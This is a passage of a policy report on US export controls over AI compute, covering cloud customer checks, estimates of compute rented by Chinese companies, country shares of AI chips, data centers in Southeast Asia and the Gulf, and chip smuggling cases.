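India has the customer check closest to the American proposal. Directions issued in April 2022 by its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, require data centers and cloud providers to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership and reason for hiring the service, and to keep the records for five years after the customer leaves. India adopted the directions to help investigate cyberattacks. The records stay with the provider until the agency asks for them, so they don't give the government a running list of who rents AI chips.

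Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies should cooperate with the government, but the law sets no compute threshold or penalties. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements that let its AI Security Institute test developers' models. Singapore's government has said it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it won't tolerate companies that use Singapore to evade them. In the United Arab Emirates, the most detailed checks on AI chips come from the American process for approving recipients and end users.

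Of these countries, only India clearly requires cloud companies to identify their customers, yet Chinese companies rent AI computing in several of them. For example, Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company.

### What a customer check can show

Cloud providers already measure each customer's usage for billing. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a provider could use the same figures to monitor and limit each customer's compute. It could also cut a customer off immediately, which an exporter can't do once it has delivered a chip. But billing records identify only an account, so the provider needs a customer check to learn who is behind it.

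A good customer check confirms that the account holder exists and shows who its registered owners are and who pays. That is enough to identify ByteDance if it rents chips under its own name, but not to identify a customer that wants to hide who it is.

A customer may rent computing through a reseller. The cloud provider then checks the reseller, and only the reseller deals with the actual user. Colocation companies, which supply a building and electricity to tenants who bring their own servers, know even less and may be unable to tell how much computing a tenant does, let alone for whom.

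A registered owner may also be a nominee, who holds shares in his own name on another person's instructions. The shareholder register lists only the nominee. Under the 25% test in the American proposal, a company with five equal owners would have no beneficial owner by shareholding, since each has 20%. The provider would then have to judge who exercises "substantial control", which is much harder to document.

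A lender can influence a company without owning any of it, so a provider that checked only a customer's owners would miss the connection. The Business Times reports, for example, that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singaporean cloud firm Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips.

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), members of an expert working group warn that a customer could split a sensitive job across roughly ten clusters, and that regulators might then need to set their thresholds ten times lower. For the remote access rule, this would mean a limit of about 76 H100s, or fewer than ten standard servers. Many universities and start-ups rent that much. Providers would have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use across all accounts to find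 the few that belong together, and most of the customers they scrutinized would be ordinary ones. Some members of the group replied that thresholds aimed at the most advanced AI would leave routine users alone. High thresholds would do that, but a customer can evade them by splitting its work.

Sellers can set their own limits without a law. Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and has not confirmed it publicly. The quota would still let Chinese customers use up to 49% of a partner's services, which for a large data center is far above the remote access threshold. Partners also need to know which of their customers are Chinese to apply it.

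### How much Chinese companies rent

Because no government collects customer lists, researchers have had to estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026, first published on 22 May) gives the widest published range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents, a more than 13-fold difference.

King calculated the upper bound by subtraction. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold chips worth about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Leading American AI developers use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million. The 5 million includes chips in data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because new chips take three to six months to install and test. Epoch AI groups many smaller buyers under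 "Other", and after sorting through that category, King arrived at 9 million H100e that anyone could rent.

The lower bound comes from rental deals that journalists have reported. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes one of the larger deals. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that cluster would provide about 90,000 H100e, so it would take seven or eight like it to reach 670,000.

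The range is wide because its two ends measure different things. The upper bound is the capacity available for rent, and Chinese companies could be using all of it only if customers elsewhere rented none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that cloud companies also rent out only part of their compute. The lower bound counts only what reporters found. Customer lists would show the true figure, but providers keep them private.

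King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's April estimate is somewhat higher, with a median of about 1 million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The author gave each known project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, which is necessarily a guess, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rely heavily on reported deals in the same few countries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

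A reported deal can also fall through. Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If those were B200s, the contract covered 250,000 H100e, more than a third of King's lower bound. ChinaTalk also counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October at sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants, so a lower bound from May is likely to be out of date.

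In ChinaTalk's newer model, rented compute was roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents in November, about a fifth of China's total supply. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third. The amount rented had not fallen, but the newer model's estimate of China's total supply is much larger. The share therefore depends on the estimate of China's own chips as much as on the rentals.

About 1 million H100e is a reasonable working figure, more than 1,300 times the threshold in the remote access rule. ChinaTalk believes the rule's legal scope covers nearly all the visible rented compute that Chinese companies could use for their most advanced models. Rentals inside the United States are harder to see, and the rule doesn't cover them. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

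## How many AI chips sit in each country

A million H100e of rented compute adds a lot to China's own supply but is small next to what American companies own. Judging such a figure requires a world total and a breakdown by country. Researchers estimate both by tracking hardware through customs, listing the large clusters they can find, or working out which companies bought the chips.

| Method | Result | What it is best for |
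|---|---|---|
| Customs records and domestic production | 72% of compute in the United States and about 10% in China, 2022 to mid-2026 | Rules that depend on the country where chips are |
| Known clusters | 75% in the United States and 15% in China, March 2025 | Questions about particular sites and their size |
| Ownership | 71% owned by five US companies, end of 2025 | Rules that depend on a company's headquarters |

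### Following chips through customs

In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an explorer that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the main result, the 72% and 10% shares in the table, and includes the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together hold about 18%.

The US share of new compute has been rising. It was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports the explorer's figures. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there is roughly half as powerful as the world average.

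In principle, a country's stock of AI chips equals what it has made and imported minus what it has exported, but customs categories don't separate AI chips from other products. Most international trade data go no finer than six-digit product codes, and the code for integrated circuits covers AI chips along with many others (Federal Reserve, 2026). The United States has a narrower code for graphics processors, but imports under that code are far smaller than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest.

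Most of the missing chips probably enter the country inside servers, which have a different customs code. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* describes this pattern for chips of all kinds. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, but its own production and its reported chip imports account for only half of that. Much of the rest arrives inside phones, computers and other goods. Anyone counting AI chips therefore has to track server imports too, and estimate how many chips a given value of servers contains.

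Servers may also cross several borders before anyone switches them on. Taiwanese manufacturers assemble many of their servers in Mexico. Mexico exported more than $60.4 billion worth of servers to American data centers in the first half of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Its server imports from Taiwan have reached $28.4 billion (S&P Global, 2026). If a server goes from Taiwan to Mexico and then to Texas, both Mexico and the United States record it as an import. Adding up gross imports would count its chips twice and make Mexico look like a major AI power.

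Subtracting server exports from server imports removes the double count but can give a country a negative number of servers. Mexico, for example, can export far more servers than it imports because its factories also build them from imported chips and other parts. The analyst therefore has to match imported parts with exported servers. Even a 5% error in half a year of Mexican exports amounts to about $3 billion, or some 86,000 H100s at Colossus's cost per chip.

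Re-exports cause similar problems. United Nations data treat Hong Kong as separate from mainland China, as AEI points out, so a chip that goes through Hong Kong to the mainland is counted twice in world exports. Two customs offices can also record different amounts for the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would count $3.2 billion worth of servers as still in Malaysia when they had already reached China.

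### Listing known clusters

The second row of the table comes from a database of about 500 large systems that Pilz and colleagues compiled. Its entries are actual sites, so it includes details that customs data lacks, such as whether a country's chips are in one place or spread across many. If a country had 50,000 chips at one site, they could train a large model together, but if they were spread across fifty sites, they would mostly be useful for running finished models.

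The database covers only 10–20% of world capacity. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its figures for China as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

At similar dates, the cluster count and the customs data differ by about 12 percentage points on the United States' share. The cluster count gives 75% for March 2025, while in the customs data the United States received 60–63% of new compute a year through the end of 2024. The 72% from customs data is closer to the cluster count, but it is for a different date.

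Much of the difference seems to come from outside the United States and China. The rest of the world has 10% of the total in the cluster count and 18% in the customs data. Companies like to announce giant sites in Texas, but a site with 2,000 chips in Thailand may get no publicity, so the cluster count can miss it. The customs data may instead overcount the rest of the world by including chips in Malaysia or Singapore that have since been moved elsewhere. The customs data are still better for national totals because they don't depend on publicity.

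### Working out who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the chip companies' sales to buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These data don't show where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build abroad. The Chinese category consists of chips that Epoch AI infers were sold to Chinese companies, mainly Huawei chips and chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls. It leaves out smuggled chips.

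Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. Outside investors or a data center developer may own part of a cluster that it lists under a technology company's name, as with some of xAI's data centers. A lawyer applying the headquarters test would need the ownership documents.

Five companies own 71% of the world's compute, and the United States contains 72% of it. These shares are similar by coincidence, since the five companies have some of their chips abroad and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

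### The world total

At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to King's total for the four American chip designers. Huawei's chips would add a little. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published by The Decoder in January 2026, gives an earlier figure that is now well out of date. Epoch AI also estimates that roughly 20 million individual chips had shipped by late 2025. This matches the H100e total because the average chip happened to be about as powerful as an H100.

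The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The 3.3-fold growth that some articles quote, such as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, is an average since 2022 and so includes that surge. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the accumulated total eventually grows at the same rate, which gives a doubling time of:

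12 months × log 2 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 9 months

On this trend, the total reached about 40 million H100e at the end of September 2026. In October, Aqib Zakaria put the United States at "upwards of thirty million" in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. If 30 million is 72% of the total, the world has about 42 million. This is only weak support for the 40 million estimate, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data and methods for much of its work.

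The trend also fits the customs data. The trend implies about 8 million H100e at the end of 2024, 12 million more in 2025 and nearly 12 million more in the first half of 2026. Weighting the US share for each period by these amounts gives 72% overall, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed recently, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. But Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The third-quarter shipments equal a tenth of all the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

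Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Applying that margin to 40 million gives a range of about 27 million to 60 million. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this makes little difference while sales grow so fast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than two years old make up only 16% of the total.

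The delay between sale and use matters more. If new chips take three to six months to install and test, as King assumed, only about 25–32 million of the 40 million H100e sold by September were running by then. Sales are the right measure for export licenses, which apply when chips are shipped, but the number running is better for estimating what anyone could do with the chips in September.

### Splitting the total by rule

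The next table divides the 40 million H100e according to the rules in force in December 2026. This split is our own calculation, not a published estimate. The ranges assume the total is correct. Every amount in the last column should be about a third lower if the true total is 27 million, or about 50% higher if it is 60 million.

| Where the chips are and which rule applies | Share (range) | H100e (range) |
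|---|---|---|
| In the United States, under US domestic law | 72% (68–78%) | 29 million (27–31 million) |
| Abroad, owned by US companies | 9% (4–13%) | 3.6 million (1.6–5.2 million) |
| Abroad, other owners, in countries where new chips need a US license | 5% (2–10%) | 2 million (0.8–4 million) |
| Abroad, other owners, in countries without that requirement | 4% (1–10%) | 1.6 million (0.4–4 million) |
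| In China | 10% (7–15%) | 4 million (2.8–6 million) |

The US and Chinese shares come from the customs data. The US range runs from 68%, the share the annual figures imply for the end of 2025, to 78%, the share of new compute the country received in early 2026. The Chinese range runs from about 7% to the cluster count's 15%. The 7% comes from ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million H100e, about 1 million of it rented abroad. The remaining 1.8 million was about 7% of the world total at the time.

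More recent estimates for China are close to the table's 4 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about 1 million abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That leaves about 3.6 million inside China. ChinaTalk's November model implies about 4.8 million.

Published comparisons of American and Chinese compute vary widely because they count different things. Zakaria's figures give a ratio of about 30 to 1, but his figure of one million for China includes only Chinese-designed chips. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about 16 to 1 for compute used in training. Counting all the chips in each country, as the table does, gives about 7 to 1.

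The three middle rows divide the 18% of the world's compute outside the United States and China, based on thin evidence. US companies probably own about half of that, or 9% of the world total. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 68% of the world's compute, while the five largest American owners held 71%, so they must have held at least 3% abroad. But SpaceX (which now owns xAI), CoreWeave and many smaller companies also have chips in the United States. If those companies held 5–10% of the world's compute there, the five largest owners must have held 8–13% abroad, or about half of the 22% that was then outside the United States and China. The 68% and 71% figures could each be several points off, so the range is wide.

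For the countries where new chips need a license, the best evidence is how much computing power Chinese companies rent there. Zakaria estimates that they can use almost 1 million H100e in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The table doubles this to 2 million H100e, or 5%, to allow for other customers and for the Gulf states. The doubling is a guess, but these countries do buy a lot of chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore ranked third in the world for chip imports relative to GDP, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. Some of those chips have probably gone elsewhere since.

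The remaining 4% has to cover companies in Japan, most of Europe and everywhere else without a destination requirement. This figure comes from subtracting two rough estimates, so it could easily be too low.

The license row counts chips in countries where a new shipment would need a US license. The chips already there don't necessarily have one. The total covers sales up to September, so the chips in Malaysia and Brazil arrived before the United States required a license for those countries. New chips need a license even in some US-owned data centers, such as those in Saudi Arabia.

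The customer also affects how much of the 7.2 million H100e in the three middle rows counts as covered. If a Chinese company rents more than the threshold amount, the remote access rule can apply to new chips at any of these sites. For a Norwegian customer, usually only the destination requirement applies, mainly to the 2 million H100e in the third row. A single percentage for the coverage of US export controls would therefore be misleading without the kind of customer specified.

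The United States, the largest row in the table, has the fewest rules specific to compute because the remote access rule doesn't cover data centers inside the country. McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to Northern Virginia unless the government closes this gap. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent 1.2 million H100e, which would take up only about 4% of the compute in the United States.

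### How much compute is 1%?

One percent of 20 million H100e is 200,000 H100e, which is 264 times the remote access threshold. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center had a capacity of 200,000 H100e in February 2025. By September 2026, 1% of the world total was 400,000 H100e. If compute rules always covered 99% of the world's chips, the amount left out would still double every nine months on the current trend.

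A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the world's total each year, but it can still train or run everything it could before. A group that held 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and bought nothing more would have had half a percent of the world's compute by September.

National estimates are also too rough to reveal even large actors. The US share differs by three percentage points between the customs data and the cluster count. At the September total, that gap equals 1.2 million H100e, as much as Chinese companies are thought to rent worldwide. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is 0.025% of the total, so it could be missing from any of these counts without anyone noticing.

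## Large data centers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and other host countries

National totals don't show who runs or rents each site. Public figures for individual sites are mostly in megawatts, because governments and grid companies track power but seldom chips. Many of those megawatts are for unfinished buildings, so operating capacity has to be counted separately from planned capacity.

### Operating and planned capacity

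The five countries that BIS added to its license list in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) have about 5.5 gigawatts (GW) of operating data center capacity. The bank DBS estimates that this is 7–9% of the world's total, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Singapore has about 1.6 GW of it in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. All 5.5 GW could power about 4 million H100s, but the real number must be far lower, since most data centers also run websites, payment systems and other ordinary software.

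Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which only 55 are operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum power demand of all 117 at about 23.5 GW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Developers have secured electricity for 12.3 GW of projects.

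Data centers may never use some of the electricity they secure. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators may sign for large amounts of power early to lock in the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. Johari told Parliament in October that data centers would have to pay for contracted electricity whether or not they used it.

The table lists sites and operators for which some detail is public. It isn't a ranking, and it includes no individual site in Indonesia, Thailand, India or Brazil, although some of those countries may have larger sites than the ones listed.

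| Site or operator | Power | Chips | Owner | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirTrunk, Malaysia | More than 420 MW of capacity | Not public | Linked to the US investor Blackstone | Not public |
| DayOne, main sites in Johor | 2.3 GW of customer bookings, much of it for future buildings | Not public | Based in Singapore | TikTok, Oracle and others |
| ByteDance's rented cluster, Malaysia | About 72 MW (our estimate) | 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, planned | A cloud operator in Malaysia | ByteDance |
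| Singtel's RE:AI, Singapore | 4 MW installed, 2 MW planned | Nvidia chips, number not public | Singtel | Mostly public agencies and researchers |
| Digital Realty's SIN13, Singapore | 50 MW planned | None yet | US company | Still being chosen |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 200 MW due in 2026, 1 GW planned | Nvidia chips, number not public | G42 leads the project | OpenAI expected |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | About 100 MW if it uses its whole approval (our estimate) | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s approved | Saudi company | Not public |

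The tenant information is the least certain part of the table. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the southern state with roughly 60% of Malaysia's data centers. A source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok, which ByteDance owns, has less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and uses the sites for ordinary processors instead of AI chips. If so, up to 900 MW of Chinese bookings could fall outside the export rules, because those processors are normally below the performance thresholds.

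Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has called the country's largest cloud operators "generally western-dominated", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. DBS links US companies to only about 30% of the 8.4 GW for which Malaysian data centers had signed power agreements by June, and describes the other users as "less clear". Chinese companies are important tenants in Johor, but no published data supports the 90% figure. The Jakarta Post reported that in late November Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China.

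### Why companies build there

Chinese demand explains a good part of the growth in Southeast Asia's data centers. US rules have barred Chinese companies from importing the most advanced chips since 2022, but until November 2026 they could rent those chips in nearby Malaysia.

Singapore has the customers and the network connections but is short of land and power. The government rations new data center capacity through tenders, and in August 2026 it provisionally gave four operators 50 MW each. Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's business in the region, told The Business Times that so many companies had approached it about its 50 MW that "we have to pick". Johor is just across the strait, and DayOne alone has bookings for 46 times Digital Realty's 50 MW.

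Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026. Some of the demand is American, and analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian bank, expect US cloud companies that can't build fast enough at home to expand in Malaysia.

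In the Gulf, the state plays a larger role. The United Arab Emirates wants an industry that doesn't depend on oil, and its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, the company that leads the country's largest AI project. The project calls for 5 GW of data centers, the first of which is Stargate UAE. At full capacity, they could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If filled with GB300s, they would hold about 4.5 million H100e, slightly more than the earlier estimate for all of China.

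### Two clusters of the same size

"Two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. In Johor, if Microsoft installed 36,000 chips for its Western customers next door to ByteDance's cluster of 36,000 of the same chips, the two sites could also face different rules, even though each would draw about 72 MW and hold about 90,000 H100e.

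| | Microsoft's cluster | The local operator's cluster for ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | No US license, provided the supplier reports each month | Needs a US license because of both the country and the tenant |
| Chips already installed | No new duty | Needs a US license by 17 February 2027 to keep serving ByteDance |
| Customer records | With a company that US courts and agencies can reach directly | With a company that answers to Malaysia, which has no disclosure law yet |

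Small changes in who rents the chips would change this result. If Microsoft rented about 330 of its chips (less than 1% of the cluster) to ByteDance, it would reach the threshold in the remote access rule and need a license for new chips. If the local operator replaced ByteDance with Malaysian banks, it could keep running its existing chips without a license but would still need one to buy more.

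The exemption, as Morrison Foerster describe it, depends on who finally receives or uses the chips, so the landlord's nationality matters less than people in the industry seem to expect. Nah thinks Digital Realty might have a "better operating advantage" as a US company, depending on how BIS applies the rule, but many of its tenants bring their own servers. Under that description of the exemption, a Singaporean bank putting its own servers in Digital Realty's building needs a license for the chips, while Amazon could put servers in a Singaporean landlord's building without one.

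Singtel, a local company without Chinese tenants, has already installed the chips for 4 MW of its 6 MW AI service, and the new destination requirement doesn't apply to them. It needs licenses only for the remaining 2 MW, or roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

### What the United States asked of the Gulf companies

In November 2025 the US government approved chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is nearly 90,000 H100 equivalents per company, about as much computing power as ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. At 1,400 watts per chip, doubled to account for supporting equipment, each full purchase would need about 100 MW, half the power of Stargate UAE's first stage.

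The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not list. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the companies must report their customers or only the location of the chips.

Most public information about the terms comes from G42. The company says it will run the chips under a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as approved under BIS guidelines, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42*. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that the company plans to verify the chips' location, track them cryptographically and monitor their use continuously. Location checks would detect a chip that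 had been moved to China, but not a user in China who logged in to a chip in Abu Dhabi. Monitoring users therefore matters more, and G42 has described it only in general terms.

The UAE also accepted political conditions, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

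G42 is one of the two Emirati companies on the approved list that BIS created in July 2026, so the 35,000-chip limit no longer applies to it while it stays on the list. The list also includes eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Department has 30 days to decide. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register. Saudi Arabia has no such list, so Humain still needs licenses.

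The list's condition that BIS approve every "end user" may not cover all of G42's customers. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item, and under BIS's older view of cloud services, a tenant receives no item. If that view still applies here, G42 could rent chips to an unlisted customer from Kazakhstan, for example, without asking BIS.

### The war with Iran

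The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. In March, attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

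Emirati officials have since been revising the project, which they first planned as one campus of 26 square kilometers. Four of Reuters' sources now expect a network of sites across the country, some possibly underground, with air defenses and backup power. The first 1 GW should go ahead roughly as planned, but the other 4 GW had no settled design in September. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

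OpenAI, the expected main tenant, had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to be on hold, according to 72news.ru's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities", which could be true even without a lease.

The war with Iran made the Gulf a riskier place for chips, but it also helped the UAE get them. When BIS eased its rules in July, one reason it gave was the UAE's "key role" in the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury.

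Spreading the project over many sites makes its compute harder to count. Inspectors can visit one campus and compare its chips with its power bill, but a dozen smaller sites, some inside mountains, would take more visits and leave more places to hide a discrepancy.

### How host governments responded to the November rule

Malaysia chose to comply. Johari told operators that if they weren't prepared to follow US rules, they "should not operate in Malaysia". On 24 November BIS added to its trade blacklist seven companies linked to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud firm under investigation. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centers not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This went further than the US blacklist could on its own, because the blacklist only restricts who can receive American goods.

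Malaysia has not accepted the accusations behind the rule. According to Malaysiakini, Johari said he had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse" without shipping manifests.

Singapore offered more help with inspections. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that the government could facilitate US checks on companies there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also said the government tracks advanced chips in Singapore and knows "exactly how they are deployed", a much stronger claim than Malaysia makes, though Singapore has not published the data. Nvidia has attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, because most go straight from the factory to other countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI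 chip exports* reports that the government is asking for "trusted access" for its own companies.

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, has suggested that Southeast Asian countries negotiate together. So far, Malaysia and Singapore have held separate talks with US officials.

Investors reacted faster than governments. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus paused their stock market listings, and AirTrunk postponed raising $1.5 billion. One source told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Analysts who follow the builders mostly expect a delay. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in the worst case Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower.

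The Chinese-facing projects are losing their financing while the American ones continue, so US companies will probably own a larger share of Southeast Asia's compute in a few years. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule also hurts telecom companies, research institutes and others that want to own chips, but that firms renting from American clouds will notice it less. The US government might not welcome all of this growth, as President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that it is unclear what policy would follow.

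### Who can impose conditions

A host government controls a data center's land, permits and grid connection, and it can send inspectors or cut the power at any time. The United States controls future chip shipments, which gives it much more leverage over companies that plan to expand than over those satisfied with the chips they have. The operator's home government can demand records from the parent company, which matters most for American cloud companies.

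| Host | Who can most easily impose conditions | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The US, through new chips; Malaysia, through permits and power | Tenants that Malaysia can't yet identify |
| Singapore | Singapore, which rations power and says it tracks chips; the US, through new chips | Chips sold through Singapore that never arrive there |
| Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | The US, through new chips | Most uses of chips already installed |
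| UAE | The US, through its list of approved companies | Possibly customers who only rent |
| Saudi Arabia | The US, through license conditions | Unknown, as the terms are unpublished |
| India | India, through the customer records that cloud companies must keep | Anything its agencies don't ask about |

India is the exception because it is in Country Group A:5, so most buyers there need no US license. An Indian company could fill a 500 MW site with Nvidia chips and rent them to customers from India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia, and the US government would have no license to attach conditions to.

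All eight countries are subject to at least one compute rule, because the US control on data centers with Chinese tenants applies worldwide. That control now covers the 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents in Japan. For other customers, Japan is probably the large host closest to having no compute rules, since most buyers there need no US license and Japan's AI law is largely voluntary. If a Japanese company rented the same chips to a newly formed firm with no Chinese owner, neither company would have to tell the US or Japanese government.

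## Smuggling cases and the countries chips passed through

Smugglers get some chips into China without a license, usually through diversion. A seller ships chips to a buyer who needs no license, and someone then moves them to a place or user that no government approved. The known schemes mostly ran through Southeast Asia, and the two largest each involve tens of thousands of chips. Almost all public information about these schemes comes from prosecutors and reporters, and courts have tested little of it so far.

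### Supermicro's servers

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert its servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, many of the servers went from American factories to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly had them repackaged and sent to China.

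Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the company's orders went to China, because the company could not have stored or used so many servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, the $510 million comes to roughly 29,000 H100e, 38 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

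The buyer accounted for one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Prosecutors have not named the buyer. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say it is a Bangkok company with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort, and that US officials suspect Alibaba was one of several final customers. Prosecutors charged neither the Bangkok company nor Alibaba in the March indictment.

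Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected it. Prosecutors say the defendants showed both non-working replicas because the real servers had already gone to China.

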